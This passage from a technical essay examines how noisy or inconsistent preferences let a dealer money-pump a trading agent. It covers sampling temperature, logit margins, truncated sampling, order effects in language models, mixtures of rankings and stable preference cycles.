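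A trading agent has an easier option, which is to keep what it holds. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a similar option, with a rule that it should refuse to answer if the sampling budget looks too small to settle the question. On grade-school mathematics problems, the model drew 22% fewer samples than a fixed vote of eight and refused 19% of the questions. On harder problems, 82.5% of the answers it gave were correct, but it refused about half of the difficult questions. These results come from a version of the rule without a proven error limit, because the proven version needs more samples than such a budget allows.

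### Storing valuations

An agent that values each item only once and reuses that value cannot trade in a cycle, so it needs no margin to protect against cycles.

The agent has to store values for items, though, rather than verdicts on pairs. Noisy verdicts on three pairs can be circular, and an agent that stored a circular set would repeat the same cycle of trades whenever a dealer offered them, like the stamp collector.

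An agent that stores its valuations keeps its errors along with its sound judgements. If it first values a lamp at 13 when the lamp is worth 10, it will refuse to trade it for any lamp it values at 12, however often it gets the chance. An agent that valued the lamp afresh each time would probably correct the mistake before long. The stored value also stays at 13 if the lamp breaks.

As a compromise, the agent can move its stored value part of the way towards each new judgement. If it moves a fraction w of the way, the long-run noise is √(w/(2 − w)) times that of a single judgement. With w = 0.1, the noise is 23% of a single judgement's, but the agent needs seven new judgements to register half of a real change. Cycles also become possible again, so the agent still needs a small margin. Alternatively, the agent can revalue an item only when it learns a new fact about that item, but a dealer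 could then prompt a revaluation by announcing a new fact.

### Refusing to go back

*There are no coherence theorems* proposes a rule that relies on memory in another way. An agent should never choose anything it considers strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. The rule is meant for agents with gaps in their preferences, such as someone who cannot rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, even if the egg comes with an extra dollar. This person might swap the egg and dollar for the album, but the rule would then block them from swapping the album for the egg alone, which is strictly worse than the egg and dollar they gave up.

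The essay argues that the rule never makes such an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance and it plans ahead. A noisy agent can't rely on this argument, because it may misjudge which option is worse, but it can follow a version of the rule that needs no valuations. Whenever it gives up an item, it records how much trading money it has, and it refuses to take that item back if doing so would leave it with less. This blocks every cycle that costs money, however large the noise. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* points out that the usual arguments exclude rules like this by assuming that an agent ignores options it can no longer reach.

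A rule against swapping back also stops the agent from correcting its mistakes. Suppose an agent holds an item worth 13, mistakenly swaps it for one worth 10, and pays a fee of 0.2. Swapping back for another 0.2 would limit its total loss to 0.4, but under the rule it stays 3.2 worse off.

For Beth, the rule means never selling a lottery ticket for less than she paid. This defeats the stochastic money pump. But if the organisers cut the prize so that the ticket is worth 30, she will refuse 40 for it because she paid 55.50. A dealer can also get around the rule by offering a near copy, such as the same stamp with a small scratch.

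A temporary ban is less rigid. Glover's *Tabu Search* (1989) describes an optimisation method that sometimes moves to a worse solution to escape a dead end, and forbids reversing any of the last t moves so that it doesn't circle back. A trading agent would have to ban items instead of reversals, because no swap in the cycle A to B to C to A reverses another. If it bans every item it gave up in its last t swaps, it rules out cycles of up to t + 1 swaps, so with three stamps it only needs to ban the last two it gave up. A longer list of banned items prevents longer cycles but leaves fewer choices. Glover reports that a stable range of list lengths both prevented cycling and led to good solutions, though no theory explained why.

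### Minimum holding periods

Control engineers face a similar problem when a supervisor picks the best of several controllers and noisy measurements make it switch back and forth rapidly. Lecture slides from TU Delft list two solutions. In hysteresis switching, the supervisor changes controllers only if the new one is better by a set threshold, and this threshold works like a trading margin. In dwell-time switching, the supervisor keeps each controller for a minimum time.

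A holding period limits how fast an agent can go round a cycle, but doesn't prevent cycles. If a dealer makes one offer per second to an agent with no margin and a holding period of a day, each cycle of three items takes about three days. A margin of 11.5τ slows the dealer about as much.

The holding period protects the agent's money much less well than the margin does, because the dealer can ask for a higher fee and wait for the agent to accept it. At a fee of 9τ, the agent accepts an equal item about once in 8,100 offers, so the dealer waits a little over two hours after each holding period and collects about 8τ per day. With a margin of 11.5τ, he could collect at most 0.3τ per day.

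Making the agent wait after a refusal as well works better. If it considers only one offer per day, a dealer needs nearly three years to make 1,000 attempts. The drawback is delay, which matters most when prices or needs change suddenly. Hespanha and Morse describe a more flexible rule in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*. They prove that a system that switches among stable linear systems remains stable if the switching is slow enough on average, even if some switches follow each other quickly. An agent with a monthly allowance of trades could similarly make several in one day when something important happens.

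### Errors that every judgement shares

Repeated judgements help only if their errors differ. Suppose a fraction ρ of the error variance is common to all judgements of an offer, perhaps because they all rely on the same misleading description. The average of n judgements then has the variance

s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, express this as an effective sample size: n judgements count as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, and never more than 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.3, sixteen judgements count as 2.9. The margin for 1,000 offers then falls from 4.3s to 2.5s, rather than to the 1.1s that sixteen independent judgements would give, and more judgements cannot bring it below 2.3s.

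*Odds Law* (2026) proves that if shared errors are never large enough to make the wrong verdict the more likely one, they only slow voting down. If they sometimes are, the majority's error rate approaches the chance of such an error as the number of votes grows. This implies that a trading agent with enough votes will accept a worthless item whenever the shared part of its error exceeds its margin, and that only a wider margin can then prevent the trade.

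Shared errors are common in language models. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found that taking the majority of three identical requests changed four models' accuracy on legal documents by less than half a point in either direction, and explains that a vote can overrule a correct answer as well as a wrong one. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared models' verdicts with human votes on 23 pairs of systems. With 25 verdicts, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the human preference on all but one pair, but GPT-6 Luna did not match it on 16 pairs at any sample size tested.

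Polling different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

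The agent can also vary the question. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe show that the best way to estimate a model's average behaviour over many prompts, given a fixed number of samples, is to take one sample from each prompt. By the same reasoning, an agent should describe an offer in 16 different ways instead of repeating one description 16 times. The evidence that this works is mixed. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried giving each voter a different strategy for solving competition problems and concluded that the idea was wrong.

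Different descriptions of an offer are still useful for measuring the error that repetition cannot remove. The agent can judge the offer several times under each description and average the results for each one. If the averages differ by more than fresh noise would produce, the excess spread is an estimate of that error. The estimate is a lower limit, because an error that occurs under every description doesn't show up in the spread.

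## How does sampling temperature determine the margin a language model needs?

When a language model answers in a single word, its operator directly sets how noisy the model's choices are by choosing the sampling temperature, whereas economists have to estimate the noise in a person's choices.

### From logits to a random choice

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The software divides the logits by the sampling temperature τ and applies the softmax function, which makes each token's probability proportional to e^(logit/τ), then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If "keep" has a logit of 12, "swap" has a logit of 11 and all other tokens have negligible probability, the model answers "swap" 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, 12% at 0.5 and 38% at 2.

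Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that sampling from a softmax at temperature τ is exactly a random utility model. It gives the same probabilities as adding an independent Gumbel error, multiplied by τ, to every logit and picking the highest total. The logit is the option's fixed value, and the temperature is the noise scale. Their proof extends the integral behind the binary logit formula from two options to the whole vocabulary. Machine learning researchers call this identity the Gumbel-max trick, and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) also proves it.

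Some software draws tokens this way. One routine in vLLM, a program for running language models, divides each token's probability by a fresh exponential random number and picks the token with the largest result. In logarithms, this division is the same as adding a Gumbel error to each token's log probability.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) points out that ordinary sampling draws new errors at every token. A model that faces the same offer twice therefore judges it with new noise each time, and this kind of noise lets an agent trade in a circle.

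Fixing the random seed, so that the software draws the same numbers each time, doesn't solve this, because the errors are attached to the words "keep" and "swap", whatever items are on offer. If a seed raises "swap" by 2 logits relative to "keep", the agent has a margin of −2 logits at every offer, and a dealer can lead it through a cycle of trades without waiting for a random error. At a temperature of 1, about 12% of seeds raise "swap" by at least that much.

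### The margin in logits

Suppose the model must answer each offer with one token, "keep" or "swap". Let d be the logit of "swap" minus the logit of "keep". The chance of a swap follows the same logistic formula as before, except that d replaces the true gain and the margin is measured in logits.

If the items are equal in value and the model has no other reason to favour either word, d is zero. A margin of τ ln 99, or 4.6τ, then limits false trades on such offers to 1%, and a margin of 6.9τ limits them to 0.1%. The last column of this table gives the larger margin that keeps the chance of even one false trade in 1,000 offers to 1%.

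| Temperature | 1% of equal items | 0.1% of equal items | 1% over 1,000 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 logits | 3.5 logits | 5.8 logits |
| 0.8 | 3.7 logits | 5.5 logits | 9.2 logits |
| 1.0 | 4.6 logits | 6.9 logits | 11.5 logits |
| 2.0 | 9.2 logits | 13.8 logits | 23.0 logits |

Default temperatures mostly lie between 0.6 and 1.0, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces that La Rosa checked in July 2026 used 1.0.

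For a one-token decision, lowering the temperature is better than widening the margin. An agent with a margin of 4.6 logits at a temperature of 1 accepts an equally good item 1% of the time, and so does an agent with a margin of 2.3 logits at a temperature of 0.5. But if the offered item is better by 4 logits, the first agent accepts it 35% of the time and the second accepts it 97% of the time.

### Converting value into logits

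A designer usually wants a margin expressed in money or some other unit of value, but the number of logits per unit differs greatly between models. Buchanan and Foster measured this number by asking twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation between 10% and 55%, and the model answered with a single letter, A or B.

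Seven of the models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and Buchanan and Foster could read their logits directly. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they mostly repeated each question 20 to 50 times and counted the answers. They assumed that a portfolio's value is its expected return minus a penalty for risk, and estimated both the penalty and the scale κ, the number of logits per point of value. One point is worth one percentage point of expected return.

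The noise scale in units of value is τ/κ, so a 1% limit on equal items takes a margin of 4.6τ/κ. At a temperature of 1, six of the models would need these margins:

| Model | Logits per point (κ) | Noise scale | Margin for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.482 | 0.67 points | 3.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.044 | 0.96 points | 4.4 points |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.632 | 1.6 points | 7.3 points |
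| GPT-4o | 0.381 | 2.6 points | 12 points |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.284 | 3.5 points | 16 points |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.039 | 26 points | about 120 points |

By Llama's estimated values, the best portfolio in the experiment is only about 40 points better than the worst, so a margin of 120 would make it refuse almost every trade. Buchanan and Foster still give Llama a perfect score for preferring portfolios with higher returns and lower risk, because their test checks only whether the better portfolio is the more likely choice. When one portfolio is better by 10 points, Llama picks it about 60% of the time.

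The scale also depends on the wording of the question and on the offers. For Qwen 3 (8B), a neutral rewording lowered it from 0.311 to 0.186 logits per point, which raises the required margin from 15 points to 25. The main estimates come from pairs that Buchanan and Foster selected for their large differences. With randomly drawn pairs, the scale was 7% to 47% higher in all seven open-weight models. A designer therefore has to measure the scale with the agent's own prompt and with offers like those the agent will meet.

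Training can raise the scale. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) until its logit gaps matched a value formula they had chosen. They trained two versions with different attitudes to risk, and the scale rose from 0.039 logits per point to 0.72 in one and 1.00 in the other. The margin for a 1% limit would then fall from about 120 points to 6.4 and 4.6, respectively. This helps only if the designer can write down what the agent should value.

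### Truncated sampling

Many systems discard unlikely tokens before they draw one, which limits the noise. The most common rule, top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose p is 0.95 and the model chooses only between "keep" and "swap". If "keep" has a probability of at least 95%, it is the whole set, so the model can't answer "swap". This happens when the logit of "keep" exceeds that of "swap" by at least τ ln 19, or about 2.94τ.

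The effect is the same as cutting off the logistic error at 2.94τ in both directions. A margin slightly above this limit stops all false trades, and therefore all cycles, however many offers a dealer makes. With a margin of 2.9τ, the agent still accepts 5% of equal items, but with 3τ it accepts none.

With p = 0.9, the limit falls to 2.2τ. Min-p, which keeps every token that is at least some fraction as likely as the most likely one, gives a limit of 3.0τ when that fraction is 0.05. Top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens, gives no limit in a two-way choice unless that number is one.

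These limits assume that the software divides the logits by the temperature before it discards tokens. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang use this order, while llama.cpp does the reverse by default. Debian's *llama-server* manual confirms the order for llama.cpp and lists a default top-p of 0.95 and temperature of 0.80. If the software discards tokens first, the limit at that top-p is 2.94 logits at every temperature.

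The difference matters if a designer moves an agent from one program to another. At a temperature of 0.5, the limit is 1.47 logits in vLLM, so a margin of 1.5 stops every false trade. In llama.cpp the limit is still 2.94, so with the same margin the agent accepts 4.7% of equal items.

The guarantee also fails if the model gives much probability to other words. Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two permitted answers. Suppose "keep" has 74%, "swap" has 2%, and the remaining 24% is spread thinly over hundreds of tokens. Top-p must include many tokens besides "keep" to reach 95%, and "swap" is the next most likely, so it can still be sampled even though "keep" leads by 3.6 logits. The designer can prevent this by allowing only the two answers. vLLM applies its list of allowed tokens before temperature and top-p, so the choice is again between two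 tokens.

### Errors that remain at temperature zero

Under greedy decoding, the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, and the formulas above give a margin of zero. But the logits can depend on things unrelated to value. Buchanan and Foster tested for this with the same twelve models, scoring each test from 0 to 1. For the open-weight models, they read the logits directly, so sampling noise does not affect those scores.

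Order had the largest effect. When both options were the same portfolio, a model scored 1 if it gave A and B equal probability. Scores ranged from 0.836 for Llama 3.1 (8B) to less than 0.001 for several models. Qwen 3 (14B) scored 0.001, which implies an average gap of at least 7.6 logits between two identical portfolios, in favour of the one listed first. If the software lists the offered item first, a margin of 4.6 logits is nearly useless, because at a gap of 7.6 and a temperature of 1 the agent would still accept about 95% of identical items.

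Given this result, a trading agent that pays a fee for each swap would lose money every time. Buchanan and Foster see no economic consequence because the model ends up with the same portfolio either way, and they are right about a single choice with no fee.

The order of the portfolios mattered less when they clearly differed. Buchanan and Foster counted how often an open-weight model's preferred letter stayed the same after they swapped the two portfolios. This never happened in 1,260 pairs where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with more risk, and in 42% of pairs designed to be equally valuable.

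The designer can largely remove this error by asking in both orders and averaging the two logit gaps, as Buchanan and Foster did for their other tests. If the designer can see only the answers, they can have the agent swap only when it chooses the offered item in both orders.

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both originals should not change the odds between them. Scores on this test ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B). Gemma's score implies that the extra option moved the gap between the originals by at least 2.7 logits on average, which is more than half of a 4.6-logit margin. A dealer could exploit this by showing the agent a decoy, so the code should present each offer on its own.

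Llama's high score overstates its stability, because the scores are measured in logits and all of Llama's logit gaps are small. A model that barely responds to value also barely responds to distractions, so it scores well. Llama's implied shift of 0.16 logits is worth about 4 points of return, compared with about 2 points for Gemma.

The models did much better on transitivity. Buchanan and Foster took sets of three portfolios, corrected for order, and checked whether the more likely choice in each pair fit a consistent ranking. Four models were consistent in every set that counted, and seven others were consistent in 95.7% to 99.4% of them. Claude 4.5 Haiku was consistent in only 85.7%, though its score comes from 25 sampled answers per pair and may include some sampling noise. Rewording the question lowered Gemma 2's score from 98.6% to 89.0%. In the open-weight models, the inconsistencies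 are fixed in the logits, so lowering the temperature would let a dealer exploit those preference cycles more reliably.

### When the model reasons first

All twelve models answered without reasoning first, whereas the strongest current models usually reason before they decide. A model that reasons makes hundreds of random draws before it answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* uses a formula in which the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to it.

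The final token's probability can therefore make a decision look far more certain than it is. Suppose a model's reasoning favours swapping in 30% of runs and keeping in the other 70%, and the model then gives the matching answer with 99.9% probability. The final logit gap is 6.9 in every run, which suggests very little noise, yet the agent still swaps in about 30% of runs. Adding a margin of 4.6 logits against swapping at the final answer only reduces that share to 27%.

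This noise also doesn't grow in proportion to temperature, so a designer can't measure it at one temperature and scale it up for another. La Rosa tested thirteen open-weight models on exam questions that they answered after reasoning. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy, while the others lost at most 10. The losses came mainly from text that ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. In tests by Roush and colleagues, a coding agent at a temperature of 2 solved none of 100 software problems with top-p sampling and 51 with a rule that kept fewer candidate tokens.

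Reasoning can still make choices more sensitive to value. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning first, logits per point rose in all four, from 0.039 to 0.182 for Llama 3.1 (8B). But Llama's average preference for the first option also rose, from 0.17 logits to 2.6, which is equivalent to an increase from about 4 points of value to 14. So reasoning may allow a narrower margin against noise but make it more important to correct for order.

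### Where to put the margin

The simplest place to set the margin is the prompt. The designer can tell the model to swap only if the offered item is worth at least 10 more, or can add 10 to the stated fee. Both methods work with any model, including one that reasons, and both express the margin in units of value. But the model may not apply the rule exactly, or may weigh a fee differently from an equal difference in value, so the designer has to test how much the instruction changes its choices.

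For a one-token answer, a bias on the logits is more precise. The software subtracts a fixed number from the logit of "swap" before sampling. vLLM does this before dividing by temperature, so the same bias protects less as temperature rises. A bias of −4.6 limits swaps for equal items to 1% at a temperature of 1, but 9% at a temperature of 2.

The bias has to cover every token that spells the answer. Buchanan and Foster found seven tokens for the letter A in Llama 3.1, including lower-case forms and forms with a space in front. The designer should apply the bias only to the final answer, since it would otherwise make the same word less likely throughout the reasoning. By default, vLLM reports probabilities from before the bias and temperature are applied, so the designer can use them to measure the original logit gap but not to check whether the margin works.

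The third possibility is to have the model output a value for each item and let ordinary code compare the two. With a margin of 10, the code rejects a swap if the held item is valued at 40 and the offered one at 47. The code applies the margin exactly, and it can average several valuations or store them for later offers. Valuing each item in a separate conversation removes the effect of option order.

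The stated values are still noisy, and the temperature no longer shows how noisy they are. They may also be inconsistent with the choices the model would make if asked directly. The code must reject any output without a clear value. La Rosa notes that incoherent text usually contains a number, which a lenient program may read as an answer. In a trading agent, that misreading would create a tremble that no margin can prevent.

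A logit bias seems to be the best way to apply the margin for an open-weight model that answers in one token. For a model that reasons, outside code seems best if the model can assign numerical values to what it trades. If it can't, the fallback is to state the margin in the prompt.

### Measuring the noise and setting the margin

Whichever place the designer chooses, the procedure is much the same:

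1. Fix the model, prompt, order of options, temperature, truncation rule and software. The agent's own code should write the prompt, so that a dealer can't choose the wording.
2. Collect test offers with known true gains, such as goods with a fixed resale price. Include gains, losses, identical items and a few terrible offers.
3. Have the model decide on each offer many times without a margin, in a new conversation each time and with its usual reasoning. Count the swaps.
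4. Fit a logistic regression, which draws a straight line through the log-odds of swapping against the true gain. One divided by the slope is the noise scale in units of value. The height of the line at zero gain, a, shows whether the agent leans towards swapping.
5. Choose a limit for false trades on equal items. For 1%, the margin is (4.6 + a) times the noise scale.
6. Add the margin and test the agent on new offers.

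For example, suppose an agent reasons about each offer and decides 100 times at each of five true gains:

| True gain | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps out of 100 | 17 | 35 | 60 | 80 | 92 |

The log-odds of a swap rise from −1.6 to 2.4 over these gains, about 0.5 per unit of gain, so the noise scale is about 2. The agent swaps 60% of the time when the gain is zero, so *a* is about 0.4. The margin is therefore about 5.0 × 2 = 10.

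With 500 decisions, the noise scale could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.4. A cautious designer would use 2.4, which gives a margin of 12. If the true noise scale is 2, the agent accepts 0.4% of equal items, 35% of exchanges worth 10 and 99% of exchanges worth 20.

The final test matters because the measurements all come from close choices, while the margin depends on the tail of the logistic curve. If the designer puts the margin in the prompt as an extra fee of 12, a thousand decisions on equal items should produce about four swaps. Ten or more would mean the margin is too narrow. If the agent accepts any of the terrible offers, it probably trembles, and the designer should add a vote or a second check instead of widening the margin.

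Buchanan and Foster show that repeated questions are most informative when the answers split fairly evenly. They suggest starting with a broad range of offers and then concentrating on those near the break-even point. Repetition is unnecessary if the model answers in one token and its logits are visible. The designer can then record the logit gap once in each order, average the two, and fit a line to the averages. The slope is κ, and the noise scale is τ/κ.

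When outside code applies the margin, the designer records the model's stated gains instead of counting swaps. If repeated valuations of the same offer have a standard deviation of 3, limiting swaps between equally valued items to 1% requires a margin of 7.0 under normal noise and 7.6 under logistic noise. Logistic noise is the safer assumption because it gives the larger margin.

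## What if the inconsistency is not independent noise?

A margin set as a multiple of the noise scale suits an agent that has one ranking and makes an independent error each time it chooses. But an agent may be inconsistent because it switches between several rankings, or because its preferences are circular. Those agents need a different margin, and the frequencies of their choices can help identify them.

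### The pattern that one ranking produces

Suppose an agent has one ranking, and its errors are independent and always come from the same distribution. Its chance of choosing the better of two items then depends only on the gap in value, and rises with the gap. If x is worth more than y, and y more than z, the gap between x and z is wider than either of the other two. So the agent must choose x over z at least as often as it chooses x over y or y over z. Decision theorists call this condition strong stochastic transitivity. In symbols, if p(x, y) and p(y, z) are both at least ½, then

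p(x, z) ≥ max(p(x, y), p(y, z)).

Suppose three ranked items are spaced one noise scale apart. Under logistic noise, the agent chooses the higher-ranked item 73% of the time in each adjacent pair and 88% of the time between the first and third, which meets the condition. If the 88% were 60%, the condition would fail, although most choices in every pair would still agree with the ranking. If it were 40%, the majority choices would form a cycle.

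A tremble with a constant rate doesn't break the condition, because it pulls every probability towards one half in the same proportion. Errors that differ from pair to pair can break it. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) gives the example of someone who ranks x above y above z, but errs 5% of the time on neighbouring items and 25% of the time on x and z. This person chooses the higher-ranked item with probability 95% for each neighbouring pair and 75% for x and z. A failed test therefore rules out a single ranking only if errors are identical across pairs.

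Uneven errors also affect the margin. If x, y and z are worth 3, 2 and 1, this person's logistic noise scale is 0.34 for neighbouring items and 1.8 for x and z. A designer who measured the noise only on neighbouring items would set a margin less than a fifth of the width needed for x and z.

### Seven models and four tasks

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven open-weight language models for this pattern. The models compared jokes by how funny they were, US cities by population and radioactive isotopes by half-life. In a fourth task, based on the Moral Machine experiment, they chose which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. Each task had 50 items, and the models judged all 1,225 pairs repeatedly, with four wordings of the instructions and both orders of presentation.

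To test for a single ranking, Chawla and colleagues ordered the items by their average win rate. They then fitted a curve relating the gap between two items' win rates to the chance that one beats the other. The curve only had to rise, so the test didn't assume logistic or normal noise. They simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve and compared the violations of strong stochastic transitivity in them with those in the real choices.

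Nearly every combination of model and task had more violations than one ranking could explain. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Mixing different prompts could have produced this result, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each wording and order. The excess violations remained statistically significant in every setting they report, but their size varied widely. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the win probabilities fell short of the condition by an average of only 0.02 percentage points more than in the simulations. For OLMo 3 7B on moral dilemmas, the excess was 9.2 points.

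Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several orderly rankings and switch between them from choice to choice. In their mixture model, the agent first draws ranking k with probability πₖ. It then flips a fair coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise chooses by the logit formula using that ranking's values. They summarise the mixture by its effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), which is 2.0 for two equally common rankings and 1.4 for a split of 90% to 10%.

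| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.6* | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 1.0 | 3.5* | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 3.0* | 1.0 | 1.1 |

(An asterisk marks a fit that did not settle properly.)

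The extra rankings sometimes reflect confusion about facts. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two rankings that together account for 41% of its choices, and 41st in its most common ranking. But an effective number of 1.0 doesn't mean a model judges well. Chawla and colleagues think some models have a single ranking of half-lives because they know too little about isotopes to be confused in several ways.

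When they hid some pairs and predicted them from the rest, the mixture usually did at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for the other two tasks.

The evidence against one ranking with identical errors seems stronger than the evidence for several rankings. A single ranking fits Gemma 4 31B's choices on three tasks, yet those choices fail the test for strong stochastic transitivity, so something other than switching between rankings must cause the violations. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish several rankings from errors that are correlated between comparisons, and that nobody has confirmed the rankings by other means, such as examining the models' reasoning. The highest counts are also uncertain, because the mixture allowed at most five rankings and was less accurate on simulated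 data that had five. The transitivity test is approximate too, because it uses an item's average win rate in place of its value.

### When the agent switches between rankings

Suppose an agent values A over B by 4 in one mode and B over A by 4 in another. Each mode is equally likely at every offer, and the noise within a mode is negligible. If the agent has no margin, a dealer can repeatedly offer whichever item it doesn't hold for a fee of 4. The agent accepts half the time, so the dealer collects an average of 2 per offer. With a margin of 3, the agent pays at most 1, and the dealer's average falls to 0.5. Only a margin above 4 stops the trading, however small the noise within each mode.

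If each mode also has logistic noise with a scale of 0.5, the margin must rise from 4 to about 5.9 to limit swaps to 1% of offers.

A designer who mistakes the switching for ordinary noise can set the wrong margin. The apparent gains in this example have a standard deviation of 4.1. Logistic noise with that standard deviation would require a margin of 10.4, but this is far wider than necessary because the switching never moves the apparent gain by more than 4. Setting the margin too narrow is more dangerous. If a mode appears at one offer in 50 and overrates an item by 40, a short test may miss it, and a margin of 10 will not protect against it.

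How long a mode lasts also matters. The mixture model draws a new ranking for every comparison. If a trading agent kept one ranking for a whole conversation, it could not trade in a circle within that conversation, for the same reason that an agent with lasting errors can't. Starting a new conversation for each offer would remove this protection.

Repeated judgements help only if the agent combines them in the right way. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give the standard example of three equally likely rankings: x above y above z, y above z above x, and z above x above y. The agent then has a two-thirds chance of preferring x to y, and the same chance of preferring y to z and z to x. If a dealer offers x for y, then z for x, then y for z, there is a 30% chance that the agent accepts all three trades and ends up with y again, compared with 12.5% if the agent flipped coins.

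Voting makes this agent worse. With a majority of 101 votes, it accepts each of the three swaps more than 99.9% of the time. Averaging its valuations helps instead. If the top item in each ranking is worth 10, the middle one 8 and the bottom one 6, all three items have an average value of 8, so the circular preference disappears as the number of valuations grows. An agent that values each pair once needs a margin above 2 to refuse all three swaps, and above 4 to also refuse the reverse swaps. If it averages 16 valuations, each in a freshly drawn mode, a margin of 1.8 limits swaps in either direction to less than 1% of offers.

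### Stable cycles

Like the stamp collector, an agent can also prefer B to A, C to B and A to C every time it is asked. Call the apparent gains from these three swaps c₁, c₂ and c₃. Without noise, the agent stops trading in this circle once it refuses any one of them. The margin therefore only has to exceed the smallest of the three gains, or equal it if the dealer charges any fee for that swap.

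For example, if the gains are 2, 5 and 9, an agent with no margin will pay up to 16 for each full cycle of trades. With a margin of 2.1, it refuses to swap A for B, a gain of only 2, so it stops when it reaches A.

This smallest-step rule works only if the agent never accepts money to take an item. Otherwise, the dealer can add 0.1 in cash to the offer of B, which raises its apparent gain to 2.1, and then charge 2.9 for C and 6.9 for A, for a net 9.7 per trip. In general, he can take up to c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − 3m per trip, so to stop him the margin has to reach the average of the three gains, which is 5.3 in this case.

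In both cases, the margin must include an allowance for noise. With logistic noise, limiting the blocked swap to 1% of offers requires a margin of c₁ + 4.6τ, which is 4.3 when τ is 0.5. Against a dealer who can pay, the earlier formula for the most an exploiter can take still holds, but only the part of the margin above the average gain counts. Limiting the average loss to 0.01τ per offer requires a margin 3.6τ above the average gain, or about 7.1 for the same τ.

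An agent may have many stable cycles, and the same margin has to stop all of them. Under the smallest-step rule, the designer finds the smallest gain in each cycle and sets the margin above the largest of these smallest gains.

The strength of a cycle can be measured from how often the agent accepts each swap. If the agent has one ranking and logistic noise, the log-odds of accepting the three swaps in any circle add up to zero. If it instead accepts each swap 73% of the time, the log-odds are about 1 per swap and 3 in total, so the average gain per swap is one noise scale. Switching between rankings can also produce a positive sum, so a positive sum shows that one ranking with logistic noise doesn't fit the choices, but not why.

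### Thresholds on separate attributes

Ignoring small differences can itself create a stable cycle if the agent does it one attribute at a time. Tversky studied this in 1969 with gambles that each offered a single prize. Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro used gambles of the same kind in 2015:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 11/24 | $20.35 | $9.33 |
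| Q | 10/24 | $21.62 | $9.01 |
| R | 9/24 | $22.89 | $8.58 |
| S | 8/24 | $24.16 | $8.05 |
| T | 7/24 | $25.43 | $7.42 |

Suppose an agent choosing between two gambles takes the one with the larger prize if their chances of winning differ by less than 3/24, and the one with the better chance otherwise. Starting with P, it accepts Q, R, S and T in turn, because each offers $1.27 more than the last and only a slightly lower chance of winning. When someone then offers P again, P's chance of winning is 4/24 higher than T's, so the agent takes it and ends up back where it started, even though its choices contain no noise.

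Adding a threshold on the prize doesn't solve the problem. If the agent also demands at least $1.50 more in prize money, it refuses Q but accepts R, which offers $2.54 more. It then swaps R for T, and T for P.

If the margin instead applies to overall value, measured by average payout, an agent without noise refuses to swap P for Q at any margin, even zero, because the swap loses 32 cents. Like an agent with Luce's threshold, it can never return to an item it gave up.

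Tversky's additive difference model covers both kinds of agent. The agent prefers x to y if

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) + …

is positive, where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the separate attributes and φ₁ and φ₂ are increasing functions. If each φ simply multiplies the difference by a constant, the sum is the difference between two overall values, and no cycle is possible. If a φ is almost flat for small differences, it acts much like a threshold, and cycles can occur. A designer should therefore have the agent combine all the attributes into one value for each item before it applies the margin.

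### Response times

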